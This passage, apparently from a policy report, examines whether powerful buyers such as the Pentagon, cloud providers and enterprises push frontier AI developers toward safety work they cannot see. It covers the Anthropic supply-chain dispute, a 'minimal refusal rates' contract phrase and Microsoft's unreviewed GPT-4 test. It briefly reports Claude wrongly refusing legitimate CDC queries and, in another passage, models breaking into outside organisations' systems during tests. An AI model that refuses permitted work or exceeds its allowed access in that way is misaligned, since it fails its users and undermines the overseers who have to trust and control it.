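Estimates of the Accord's wider effects are less certain. Bossavie, Cho and Heath (2023) compared clothing workers with other workers in national surveys and found a marked improvement in working conditions after the collapse. But the government raised the industry's minimum wage in the same year, and a second group of mostly North American brands ran its own safety programme, so the improvement cannot all be attributed to the Accord. Grier, Mahmood and Powell (2023) estimated statistically how the industry would have developed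 without the agreements, and concluded that it would have had many more factories and jobs. That estimate depends on finding a good stand-in for Bangladesh, and automation or mergers might explain some of the difference.

### Boudreau's experiment

A randomized experiment in Bangladesh provides stronger evidence on a narrower question. Bangladeshi law requires larger factories to have a safety committee of workers and managers, but the government hardly enforced it. *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law* (Boudreau, 2024) describes an experiment with the 29 companies in the North American group, which agreed to enforce the law first at some of 84 supplier factories, chosen at random. The chosen factories had to set up a working committee, train it and report on what it did, while the others carried on as before.

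Compliance with the law improved, and objective measures of safety improved slightly. Boudreau found no sign that wages, employment or productivity suffered. The gains came mainly from factories that were already well managed. Badly managed factories did not become safer, and their workers became less satisfied with their jobs.

So powerful buyers can cause suppliers to do safety work they had been neglecting, at little cost. It helped that the buyers enforced specific duties, such as holding meetings and inspecting the premises, much as the Acea utility's engineers checked a list of visible items. The experiment was too small to measure any effect on serious accidents. It also tested what committees add in factories whose buyers had already sent in engineers, not what would have happened if the buyers had done nothing.

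### Studies of customer concentration

Case studies cannot show whether suppliers with a few large customers usually behave differently from those with many. Listed US companies disclose information about their largest customers, which lets researchers compare the two groups. Most of these researchers have studied profit or innovation rather than hidden quality.

Studies of how large customers affect their suppliers' profits and innovation have had mixed results. Patatoukas (2012) found that companies with more concentrated customers tended to be more profitable. Irvine, Park and Yildizhan (2016) found that concentration reduced profit early in the relationship and increased it later. Krolikowski and Yuan (2017) found more innovation among suppliers with concentrated customers, whereas Köhler and Rammer found that suppliers facing powerful buyers were less likely to do research at all. These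 last two results need not conflict, because a company with a few large customers may depend on them or may be the only one that can serve them.

For workplace safety, the closest evidence concerns companies' finances rather than their customers. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016) found that injury rates in US companies rose with debt and after a loss of cash, and fell after a windfall. Caskey and Ozel (2017) found injury rates 5% to 15% higher in companies that barely met analysts' profit forecasts, which suggests that managers cut safety to meet them. If a strong buyer leaves a supplier short of cash, the supplier's safety work may suffer even when the buyer can't see that work. For the same reason, a supplier that earns more from a long relationship with a large customer could do better on safety.

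In all of these studies, the large customers may have chosen suppliers that were already safer or more profitable. To separate the customers' influence from their choice of supplier, a study would need a change in customer concentration that had nothing to do with the supplier, such as a merger between two of its customers.

### How close are these markets to frontier AI?

| | Injectable drugs | Bangladeshi clothing | Frontier AI |
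|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | Often one or two per drug | Thousands | A handful |
| When failures appear | Often after an inspection, sometimes years after the neglect | Suddenly, possibly after years | Quickly for ordinary faults; perhaps never for some neglect |
| Who is harmed | Patients, more than hospitals | Workers, not the brands or their customers | Customers and outsiders |
| Joint action by buyers | Routine on price, rare on reliability | Routine on safety after 2013 | Possible, but many buyers compete with each other |

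AI has few suppliers, so it resembles the drug market more than the clothing market. The Accord could shut out a clothing factory because hundreds of others were ready to take its orders. A group of banks or ministries might hesitate to shut out a frontier developer, as the FDA hesitates to close a drug factory, because few others could replace it.

Customers can switch AI models more easily than a drug company can open a new production line. But the hospitals' experience suggests that customers will need a reason of their own to leave a careless developer, even after someone finds a way to rate developers.

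Repairs to a building last for years, and any competent engineer can confirm them. Much of an AI developer's safety work is neither lasting nor easy to check, so an agreement like the Accord would be most useful for measures that are both, such as protecting model weights or keeping a channel for employees to report concerns.

The brands acted together because the dead workers had been sewing the brands' labels into clothes and campaigners could show photographs of those labels in the rubble, not because the collapse had injured their customers. By contrast, someone harmed by an AI-assisted attack may never learn which model the attacker used, let alone which large customers paid for its development.

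## What have governments asked of AI developers as buyers?

In February 2026, the US Department of Defense told Anthropic to drop its last two restrictions on military use of Claude. Anthropic refused, and the government tried to bar it from all federal work and from any business with defence contractors. The Pentagon is about as powerful as a buyer can be, but the dispute was over what a customer may do with a model, which anyone can read in a contract. The case therefore reveals much less about how buyer power affects safety work that customers cannot see.

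### The agreements of 2025

In the summer of 2025, the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The companies were to develop military prototypes of their models for uses such as logistics and intelligence, according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*. Anthropic's agreement ran for two years, so it was worth at most $100 million a year. That is about 2% of the company's 2025 revenue and about 0.2% of its annualized revenue for the first nine months of 2026.

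The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of what followed and sets out the facts that neither side disputed. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version made for national security work. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before trusting it with classified projects. Claude also obtained the highest federal cloud-security certifications for unclassified data. A developer that wants such business has to invest in security, at least in the parts that inspectors examine.

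The Pentagon also tests the models themselves. Before a new version of Claude goes into service, Pentagon staff and outside cloud providers check the model's security and try it on prompts that imitate real tasks. Anthropic answers questions but does not run or supervise the tests. Few customers could test a model this thoroughly, but these tests still have the limits of any test of a finished model.

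Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than its terms for the public. They allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had only the contract to enforce these two limits. It could not see the Pentagon's prompts or how the Pentagon used the model, so the seller had to trust the buyer to comply.

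### The demand for "all lawful uses"

In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 9 January 2026, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

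Amodei gave partly technical reasons in his emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who led the talks. He argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough to select and attack targets by itself, given the harm a mistake could do. On surveillance, he argued that existing law did not account for what AI makes possible, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

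Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns understandable but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Otherwise he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs.

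Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The formal designation followed on 3 March, supported by a four-page memo that Michael had written the day before. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" to a deal.

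Anthropic stood to lose far more business from other customers than from the Pentagon. More than 100 enterprise customers contacted the company in alarm, and one partner replaced Claude with a rival model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, many times what the Pentagon paid it.

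A buyer cannot impose a loss like that just by leaving. The California court made the same distinction when it found that the government had used its power as a sovereign rather than as a party to contracts. As a customer, the Pentagon accounted for too little of Anthropic's business to force it to agree.

### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI signed a new agreement for the Pentagon's classified networks on 27 February, the day of the deadline. The company published part of the text in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) and claimed that the agreement contained more protections than any earlier classified deal, including Anthropic's.

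| | Anthropic's terms before the dispute | OpenAI's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | Uses the policy does not ban | All lawful purposes, with stated limits |
| Surveillance of Americans | No mass surveillance | No intentional domestic surveillance, consistent with applicable law |
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | Not where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control |
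| Who runs the model | The Pentagon or its contractors | OpenAI supplies it through the cloud only |
| What the developer can check | Neither prompts nor use | OpenAI says its own filters and security-cleared staff can verify the limits |

On 2 March, OpenAI added the surveillance wording, which also covers personal data bought from commercial sources. The Pentagon confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would need a separate agreement.

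The contract's limit on autonomous weapons is only as strict as the rules it refers to. OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so later changes would not loosen the limit. The published text cites a Pentagon directive dated January 2023, but the sentence that limits autonomous weapons refers to "law, regulation, or Department policy" without giving a date. The Intercept concludes that the agreement ultimately allows whatever the government considers legal. Amodei, whose company was losing business that OpenAI had just won, dismissed OpenAI's technical safeguards as "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff.

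One advantage of OpenAI's arrangement over Anthropic's is that a developer that runs the filters can notice a breach and end the contract, while a usage policy that the developer cannot monitor depends on the customer's good faith. But running the filters also makes it easier for the developer to interfere with a model in service, the risk Michael's memo had raised about Anthropic. The published terms leave the filters to OpenAI's discretion and do not oblige it to do any particular amount of safety work.

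### "Minimal refusal rates"

In September 2026, The Intercept published contract files it had obtained by suing the Pentagon under the Freedom of Information Act. One file, P00003, extended OpenAI's 2025 agreement and required the company to test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as models designed for national security that "have minimal refusal rates". A separate paper, signed by both sides on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI agreed to a version of P00003 that day.

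OpenAI denies ever accepting that phrase. It says that the file is an early draft from the Pentagon and that the final contract omits the phrase because OpenAI rejected it.

The government's account of the document changed. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the files it received was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation within hours, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI. Days later the lawyer wrote that it was not the final version and that the correct one would follow. A Pentagon spokesman said the phrase does not appear in any active contract with OpenAI. That claim is narrower than OpenAI's, because it would also be true if a later contract had replaced one containing the phrase. Neither side gave The Intercept the full contract. The agreement of 27 February has a section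 under the same heading, but the Pentagon blacked out its text.

OpenAI's own explanation confirms that the Pentagon asked for such a model. Whether OpenAI ever agreed is unresolved.

The phrase could be a request to weaken safeguards or a request to correct mistaken refusals. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, thinks it probably means few safeguards or none. But some refusals are mistakes. In 2025, Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention because the agency was using the commercial model and its legitimate questions resembled dangerous ones. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. A buyer who only counts refusals cannot distinguish such a fix from a general loosening of safeguards, which is the danger that Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model describes.

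### Two rulings on the designation

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and Anthropic challenged them in different courts.

| | District court, California | Appeals court, Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Law | Section 3252, on defence purchasing | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Must the supplier have bad intentions? | Yes | No |
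| Did the government punish Anthropic for its speech? | Yes | No; it acted because negotiations had failed |
| Outcome | For Anthropic | For the Pentagon, by two votes to one |

In court in California, the Pentagon dropped its claim that Anthropic could switch Claude off in the middle of an operation. Anthropic had shown that it cannot reach a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and that the model stays the same until a new one replaces it. The Pentagon argued instead that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model to suit its own moral views. Judge Rita Lin found no evidence of such a plan and noted that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. She added that the Pentagon could still choose another supplier.

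The appeals court had given earlier signs of how it might rule. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court refused in April to suspend the designation, weighing limited financial harm to one company against judicial interference in military purchasing during a war. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model was unpredictable, while Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson called the designation "a spectacular overreach". Katsas wrote the September ruling, and Henderson dissented.

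The majority asked only whether Hegseth's judgment was reasonable. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the court relied on Claude's refusals to answer researchers at one agency, apparently the CDC, and on evidence that Anthropic had said a potential operation would break its terms. The majority thought the risk that a model might refuse during combat, and that soldiers could die as a result, was sufficient whatever the developer's motives. The California court had read what seems to be the same episode differently, finding that one executive had questioned an operation and that Amodei had then assured the Pentagon he did not object.

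The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer points out in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the ruling could reach much further than AI, because a cloud company that threatens to cut off a customer for not paying could also disrupt a government system. The firm advises contractors that they may have to identify and report any use of Claude in federal work, and stop it if the Pentagon tells them to.

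On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes US companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Full courts seldom agree to such requests, but Morse expects this one to, because since 2018 it has reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The press had reported no decision by early December, so the second designation still stood.

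Michael told CNBC on 20 November that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities", as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He also complained that Anthropic forbids using Claude to manage battles or develop weapons. Those restrictions are broader than the two that the California court found at issue in February.

### The argument for control over lawful use

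The government can make its case without claiming that Anthropic is hostile, because an elected government answers to voters and courts for how it fights and a company does not. If each supplier could add limits beyond those set by law, the military's options would depend on the opinions of a few executives. Even Khlaaf, who objects to models with few safeguards, is troubled that companies now make decisions in warfare that she thinks belong to states.

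A commander also has to know in advance what a tool will do. Michael testified that Anthropic's leaders had told him the Pentagon would have to call the company, in real time, for an exception to one of its limits. Anthropic presumably meant this as a concession, but a commander cannot plan an operation around an exception the company might refuse. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) says the California court gave too little weight to that uncertainty. The problem extends to contractors, because a company that builds weapons with Claude's help would bring Anthropic's terms into the Pentagon's supply chain.

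These are good reasons for a government to insist on "all lawful uses" and to buy elsewhere if a developer will not agree, but weaker reasons to bar a company that sells trucks to the army from using Claude for its payroll. A use can also be lawful even if the model is unfit for it. It may be legal to use a model that confuses a bus with a troop carrier, and the developer may be the first to know that the model makes this mistake.

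### The federal purchasing clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs purchasing programmes for the whole federal government, published a draft AI clause in March 2026. It would have written much of the Pentagon's position into civilian contracts as well. Its main terms would affect safety work differently:

| Term in the March draft | Effect on safety work |
|---|---|
| The government may use the model for any lawful purpose | Restricts it, by overriding the developer's limits on use |
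| The model may not refuse a request because of the developer's own policies | Restricts it, by overriding safeguards built into the model |
| The contractor must report security incidents promptly | Could reward it, if neglect leads to incidents that the contractor detects |
| The government may test the model | Could reward it, for qualities that tests can measure |
| The contractor may not train models on government data | Neither; it protects confidentiality |
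| The AI must be American and politically neutral | Neither |

The two terms in the middle of the table are the most useful for safety, but neither covers much of the work that buyers cannot see. A duty to report incidents can even favour a contractor that does not look for them. Under the terms in the table, a developer would not be paid more for testing its models more thoroughly than its rivals.

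GSA later revised the draft and gave contractors until 3 August to comment. *GSA’s draft AI procurement rule has improved but needs further reforms* (Robles, 2026) reports that they thought the new version was better but still wanted changes. The revision may have changed any of the terms above.

### What the dispute implies for hidden safety work

None of the demands described so far concerns how hard a developer's red team works or how much computing power its alignment researchers get. A developer that accepts "all lawful uses" may test its models more carefully than one that refuses. Anthropic's willingness to lose a contract over its limits is some evidence that its managers will give up revenue for their principles, but neither that nor OpenAI's willingness to sign shows how much either company spends on safety.

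The dispute may still affect hidden work indirectly. Amodei's warning about autonomous weapons was partly a report on his own product, based on the company's training and testing. If a customer punishes a developer for such a report, other developers have less reason to run tests that might produce one, or to tell the customer what they find. In Baake and von Schlippenbach's model, the buyer responds to an honest report of poor quality by paying less but keeping the relationship going. The Pentagon's response was closer to ending the relationship than to lowering the price.

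The government could reply that it had no way to separate the technical warning from the politics. Anthropic's position on surveillance rested partly on its opinion of US law, and the company said that giving up its limits would contradict its "deeply held values". A buyer who receives a technical warning and a moral objection together may well discount the warning.

In October, 17 former national security officials from administrations of both parties argued that no company can keep a commitment to safety if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes may lead to a designation, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. These officials supported Anthropic in court, and their prediction concerns safeguards the Pentagon can see. A developer afraid of the Pentagon would have little reason to cut safety work that the Pentagon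 never notices.

A government contract might also do less to encourage hidden safety work if the developer could lose it for reasons unrelated to safety. In the earlier example of repeated dealing, with a 25% chance that the buyer discovers neglect, the developer had to gain about $9 million a year to make $20 million of hidden safety work worthwhile. A $100 million contract could easily provide that. But if the developer also saw a 50% chance each year of losing the contract for unrelated reasons, it would need to gain about $98 million, nearly everything the contract pays. Since February 2026, any supplier to the Pentagon has had reason to consider that chance higher than before.

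This applies to safety work done to keep one customer's business. Anthropic makes most of its models for general use, and its commercial customers also give it reasons to be careful. The effect should be strongest for work that only the Pentagon would value, such as testing Claude Gov on classified tasks. It is unknown whether any developer has changed its hidden safety work because of the dispute.

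### When governments asked for more safety

By August 2026, the US government was also asking for safeguards. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the White House was working with developers on safety measures that it kept secret, and that the companies were offering ideas in order to keep their federal contracts. Companies with government business to lose were thus proposing safety measures, as the optimistic view of powerful buyers predicts. But outsiders cannot tell whether secret measures are expensive or only look good to officials, and members of Congress criticised the administration's approach as "ad-hoc". The voluntary White House accord of September added no duty that a purchasing officer could enforce.

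European governments have relied more on standard terms. A network of public buyers supported by the European Commission publishes model contract clauses for AI, which it updated in 2025. The version for high-risk systems requires the supplier to manage risks, keep technical documentation and records, allow for human oversight and cooperate with audits. The clauses are optional and, when used, bind whoever sells the finished system to the public body. A software firm that sells a system built on Claude or ChatGPT can promise to document its own work but has little power to inspect the work of Anthropic or OpenAI. Like the downstream firm in Laufer and colleagues' model, it would have a duty to make the product safe, while the developer would have none under the contract.

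British guidance from 2024 is less demanding. It suggests that departments ask bidders whether they use AI to write their tenders or deliver the service. The answers would show a department where AI is used, but not how safe it is.

California went further in March 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom ordered officials to design certifications for companies that sell AI to the state. Sellers would have to explain their safeguards against harms such as illegal content, bias and civil rights violations. A written explanation takes little effort to produce, so the requirement would reward hidden work only if the state checked what sellers wrote. The order also told officials to make their own assessment when the federal government labels a company a supply-chain risk. This matters for bargaining because a developer that can keep selling to California has less to fear from losing federal customers.

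The vetting that Anthropic went through before 2026 was probably more demanding than any of these. A developer that failed it could not sell to the Pentagon for classified work. Governments have used the threat of exclusion mainly for security, where inspectors have established standards to apply. They have no comparable standard for how thoroughly a developer should search its models for dangerous abilities.

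### When agencies needed the seller

Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers, but he also praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and threatened to force Anthropic to keep supplying Claude. The order banning Claude allowed six months to remove it, and the Pentagon expected Anthropic to keep providing it in the meantime. The military used Claude to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed, according to a CNBC report cited by Freedom Bunker. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, relaying Al Jazeera, says Claude was also reportedly used in the January operation that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro.

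The government depended on Anthropic even more for Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and fixing weaknesses in software. In April, a month after the designation, Amodei discussed working together on Mythos with senior White House officials, and news reports cited by the California court said that the NSA and NASA had begun to use it. Michael told CNBC that Mythos was a separate national security matter. But in June, the trade publication Nextgov reported that parts of the NSA had lost access to a later version, Mythos 5, amid the dispute.

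An agency that has no substitute for a developer's model can still bargain over the written terms of a contract. It would find it much harder to punish careless safety work that it cannot prove, because its only penalty would be to stop buying, and that would harm its own defences before it harmed the developer.

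## How do cloud providers and large enterprises influence developers' safety work?

Amazon, Google and Microsoft know more about frontier developers than most other buyers do. They sell the developers computing power, resell their models and own shares in them. A cloud provider could use this position to insist on careful safety work. Microsoft and OpenAI once set up a joint board to review models before release, but Microsoft then tested an early version of GPT-4 on the public without the board's approval.

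### What cloud providers can see and demand

In January 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to supply documents about their partnerships. Its staff published their findings in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). The companies supplied information only up to September 2024. The staff also removed many names to protect trade secrets, so readers often cannot tell which partnership a contract term belongs to.

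Cloud providers' strongest leverage over developers is computing power. Developers had agreed to spend much of each provider's investment on that provider's own services. Switching providers is also slow, because a developer may have to rewrite software built for one type of chip. In July 2019, OpenAI agreed to move to Microsoft's cloud, and it was apparently still moving 17 months later. A provider that cut off a careless developer would lose a large customer, but it might not lose much money while chips were scarce. One provider noted that if its partner ran out of funds, it could resell the capacity or use it itself.

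At least one contract barred the developer from releasing a new model on its own service before offering it on the partner's cloud. Such a clause gives the provider a chance to check the model, though the provider that described its demands for equal treatment was concerned with prices, features and marketing.

Some providers also had rights to information. At least one received advance notice of important decisions, and at least one partnership let staff from one company work inside the other's teams. An embedded engineer could notice a red team stopping early, as the ministry's engineers did in the earlier example. But providers wanted this access largely to learn how to build models, and one described its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model was competitive. A developer has good reason to hide its methods from a future rival, including those a safety inspector would need to see.

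The FTC staff hardly mention safety in their account of the terms. They quote a company spokesperson who promised "stronger collaboration across safety and security" when Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in 2024. The staff were studying competition, so they may have left out safety terms.

### The terms in 2026

The partnerships have changed considerably since then. Microsoft (2026) announced new terms with OpenAI in April, and Anthropic announced a larger deal with Amazon the same month. The table also draws on accounts of Anthropic's prospectus and contracts from Hindustan Times, Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* and Rijo's (2026) *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*.

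| | Microsoft and OpenAI | Amazon and Anthropic | Google and Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Microsoft remains OpenAI's main cloud partner | Anthropic will spend over $100 billion in ten years and get up to 5 gigawatts of capacity | Anthropic will spend about $114.5 billion through 2033 |
| Distribution | New products normally reach Microsoft's cloud first, but OpenAI can sell through any cloud | Over 100,000 customers run Claude through Amazon | Google resells Claude |
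| Payments | OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a cap | Amazon keeps a fee on sales | Google keeps a fee on sales |
| Investment | Microsoft is a major shareholder | Amazon has a stake of about 9%, with a limit of 12% | Google has committed up to $40 billion |
| Technology and information | Microsoft can use OpenAI's models and products through 2032 | Amazon can see Anthropic's prices and commercial terms | Google can see them too |

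Microsoft has lost some of its leverage over OpenAI. It gave up its exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models in exchange for no longer paying OpenAI a share of its sales of them, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026). Microsoft had reportedly considered suing OpenAI and Amazon over a $50 billion cloud agreement (Quartz, 2026). OpenAI can now reach customers through other clouds, so it has less to lose by displeasing Microsoft, and Microsoft would find it harder to make demands, including demands about safety.

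The new terms also removed a reason to misjudge a model's abilities, because OpenAI's payments to Microsoft no longer depend on the technology. Under the earlier agreement that Microsoft (2025) described, the payments would end once an expert panel verified that OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do most human work. OpenAI therefore stood to gain from a generous assessment and Microsoft from a sceptical one.

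Investors have tied some of Anthropic's funding to things they can measure. Rijo reports that Google can make $30 billion of its investment depend on revenue targets, and that Amazon's depends partly on computing capacity. As in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a reward for revenue can draw staff away from work that nobody measures. The effect is probably small for a company that already has so much cash. Anthropic has redacted the targets and many other terms, so outsiders cannot rule out that some of the money also depends on safety.

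Amazon's shares in Anthropic give it a reason to care about visible failures. If a serious accident cut Anthropic's value of about $2 trillion by a tenth, a 9% stake would lose about $18 billion. Avoiding that loss would easily justify paying for inspectors. But the stake also gains value when Anthropic grows quickly, and Amazon has few or no votes it could use to force a delay.

### The safety board and the test in India

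In a 2023 description of its safety policies, Microsoft said that it and OpenAI had agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review by their joint Deployment Safety Board, either before a model's first release or before someone built it into a product. The companies set up the process in 2021 and used it for several models, including GPT-4. This gave Microsoft, as a distributor, a formal part in deciding whether a model was ready. The description is Microsoft's own, and it is hard to tell from outside how demanding the reviews were.

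In 2022, Microsoft quietly tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* relays an April 2026 investigation by The New Yorker, which found that Microsoft went ahead without the board's clearance and against OpenAI's advice. The investigation drew on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents, including memos by Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei, who both left OpenAI after falling out with its leadership and now run rival companies.

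When Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, described the test to The New York Times in June 2024, Microsoft denied that the test had used GPT-4. Days later, the company confirmed that small tests in India had used an early version of the model and that the board had not reviewed them first.

OpenAI's account is less clear. Windows Central reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not mention the test when he had the opportunity, and that the company's lead counsel disputed allegations in the original report. That report covered several disagreements over safety reviews, so the counsel may not have been referring to the India test.

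Microsoft was trying to catch up with Google in search. Skipping the review saved it time immediately, while any harm would have fallen largely on users who did not know they were part of a test. OpenAI depended on Microsoft for money and computing power, so it could hardly end the relationship. In January 2023, Microsoft announced another multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI.

One incident is weak evidence of how the board usually worked, because outsiders would not have heard about a launch it delayed. But the optimistic view of powerful buyers depends on the buyer wanting more care than the developer would take on its own, and a distributor racing a competitor may want less. Microsoft's April 2026 summary of the partnership does not mention the board, and it is unclear whether the board still reviews models.

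### What enterprises ask for before they buy

A bank or insurer has no engineers inside the developer, so it relies on documents and contract terms. Its security staff typically send a long questionnaire and ask for a SOC 2 report, and some now also ask for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Its lawyers then negotiate over data, indemnities and liability.

| Requirement | What the customer gets | Effect on other people |
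|---|---|---|
| Security report | Some assurance that its data are safe | Helpful if the same controls protect the model's weights |
| AI management certificate | Evidence of good procedures to show its own regulator | Small, unless the procedures change what the developer does |
| Ban on training with its data | Confidentiality | Little or none |
| Immediate deletion of its prompts | Confidentiality | Possibly harmful, because the developer cannot look back for misuse |
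| Copyright indemnity | Protection if a rights holder sues | Gives the developer a reason to avoid copying, but does nothing about accidents or attacks |
| Insurance | Money after a loss | Depends on whether the insurer checks the developer's work |

Most of these terms protect the customer's secrets or money. They serve the public interest mainly through security, because keeping intruders out of customer data may also make it harder for them to reach the model weights.

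Data retention terms can work against safety. AI developers often keep business customers' prompts for about 30 days so that they can investigate misuse, but some large customers negotiate to have nothing kept. A hospital has good reason to ask for this, but if someone uses its account to prepare an attack, the developer will have less evidence of what happened. Mowshowitz lists problems over data retention in Claude Fable, one of Anthropic's most capable models, among the reasons for the company's weaker third quarter. If he is right, customers do act on these terms, though for their own protection.

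Indemnities sometimes encourage customers to be careful. Since 2023, Microsoft has promised to defend business customers against copyright claims over its AI products, as long as they keep the built-in filters on. Developers could cover other harms on similar conditions, but their standard contracts usually limit most liability to about a year's fees.

Insurers could in principle reward hidden safety work, because an insurer that covers many customers has a reason to inspect the developer on behalf of all of them. But the amounts insured are currently too small. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, although one of its sources thought the true figure was much lower. If safety work lowers the yearly chance of a claim for the full amount by one percentage point, it saves the insurer $3 million a year on average. The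 insurer's discount could not exceed that saving, and the work in the earlier example costs $20 million.

Many insurers want to avoid the risk because one faulty model could produce claims from thousands of customers at once. In late 2025, several large insurers asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI from business policies, and standard exclusions for generative AI became available in January 2026. Some newer firms see an opportunity. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which launched in 2025, combines insurance with a safety standard and regular tests of AI agents. It tests finished products, so the results provide little evidence of how carefully a frontier developer trained the underlying model.

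The customer usually cannot fill that gap. In Fast Company Middle East, Laufer gives the example of a company that builds software to summarise doctors' notes. The company can check the summaries with clinicians, but it cannot easily find weaknesses its software inherits from the general-purpose model.

### How buyers say they choose

The best-known surveys of enterprise buyers come from venture capital firms that own shares in AI developers. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, surveyed 600 US technology decision-makers in 2024 about why they moved to a new model. Security and safety came first with 46%, followed by price (44%), performance (42%) and new capabilities (41%). These figures are too close together for the order to mean much. The top answer also combines two concerns, since a bank could choose it out of fear of leaking client records or out of fear that criminals might misuse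 the model.

Of 150 technical leaders Menlo surveyed a year later, only 11% had changed supplier in the previous 12 months, while 66% had moved to a newer model from the same supplier and 23% had made no change. Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI, surveyed 100 chief information officers in 2025 and found that 37% used five or more models, up from 29% the year before. Companies that use several models can move work from one to another without ending a contract, so the 11% figure probably understates how easily they can shift business between suppliers.

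Buyers had a stronger reason to ask about safety after the summer of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into outside organisations' systems during tests. No published survey seems to compare buyers' requirements before and after the disclosures. The available sales figures don't show customers leaving Anthropic in large numbers, but they mostly cover the months before the disclosures. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* reports that the number of customers spending at least $100,000 a year grew from more than 950 to more than 11,900 in the year to 30 September, and that existing customers spent about nine times as much as a year earlier.

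Quarterly revenue is more informative. It grew by about 144% between the first and second quarters of 2026 and by about 45% between the second and third. Some customers may have held back because of the incidents, but a slowdown was likely anyway after such rapid growth. The US government's order on foreign nationals also interrupted access to Anthropic's top models in June. Mowshowitz thinks customers disliked several of Anthropic's recent models and that OpenAI's Astra impressed them. On his reading, buyers react quickly, but mainly to faults they notice in their own work.

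### What easy switching does to hidden effort

A customer who can move to another model within days can punish a developer for a visible failure. Cloud marketplaces make switching easier by offering rival models through the same account and bill. But the repeated-dealing model also depends on the customer staying with a careful developer. In the earlier example, a developer had to gain about $9 million a year from a customer before $20 million of hidden work was worthwhile. If 11% of such customers left each year for reasons unrelated to safety, the developer would need to gain about $20 million a year.

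Splitting a customer's business among several developers has a similar effect. Suppose the business is worth $60 million a year to a developer before the cost of safety work, which is more than the $29 million needed to make that work worthwhile. If the customer splits its business among three developers, each gets $20 million, which only covers the cost of the work and leaves the developer no profit to lose. Other customers can make up the difference, so this matters most for safety work that only one customer wants.

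A customer that uses several models can monitor their developers better by giving the models the same tasks and comparing their faults. Holmström pointed out that comparing agents helps to separate neglect from bad luck. But this works only for mistakes the customer can see, so it would not help the customer discover that one developer guards its weights carelessly.

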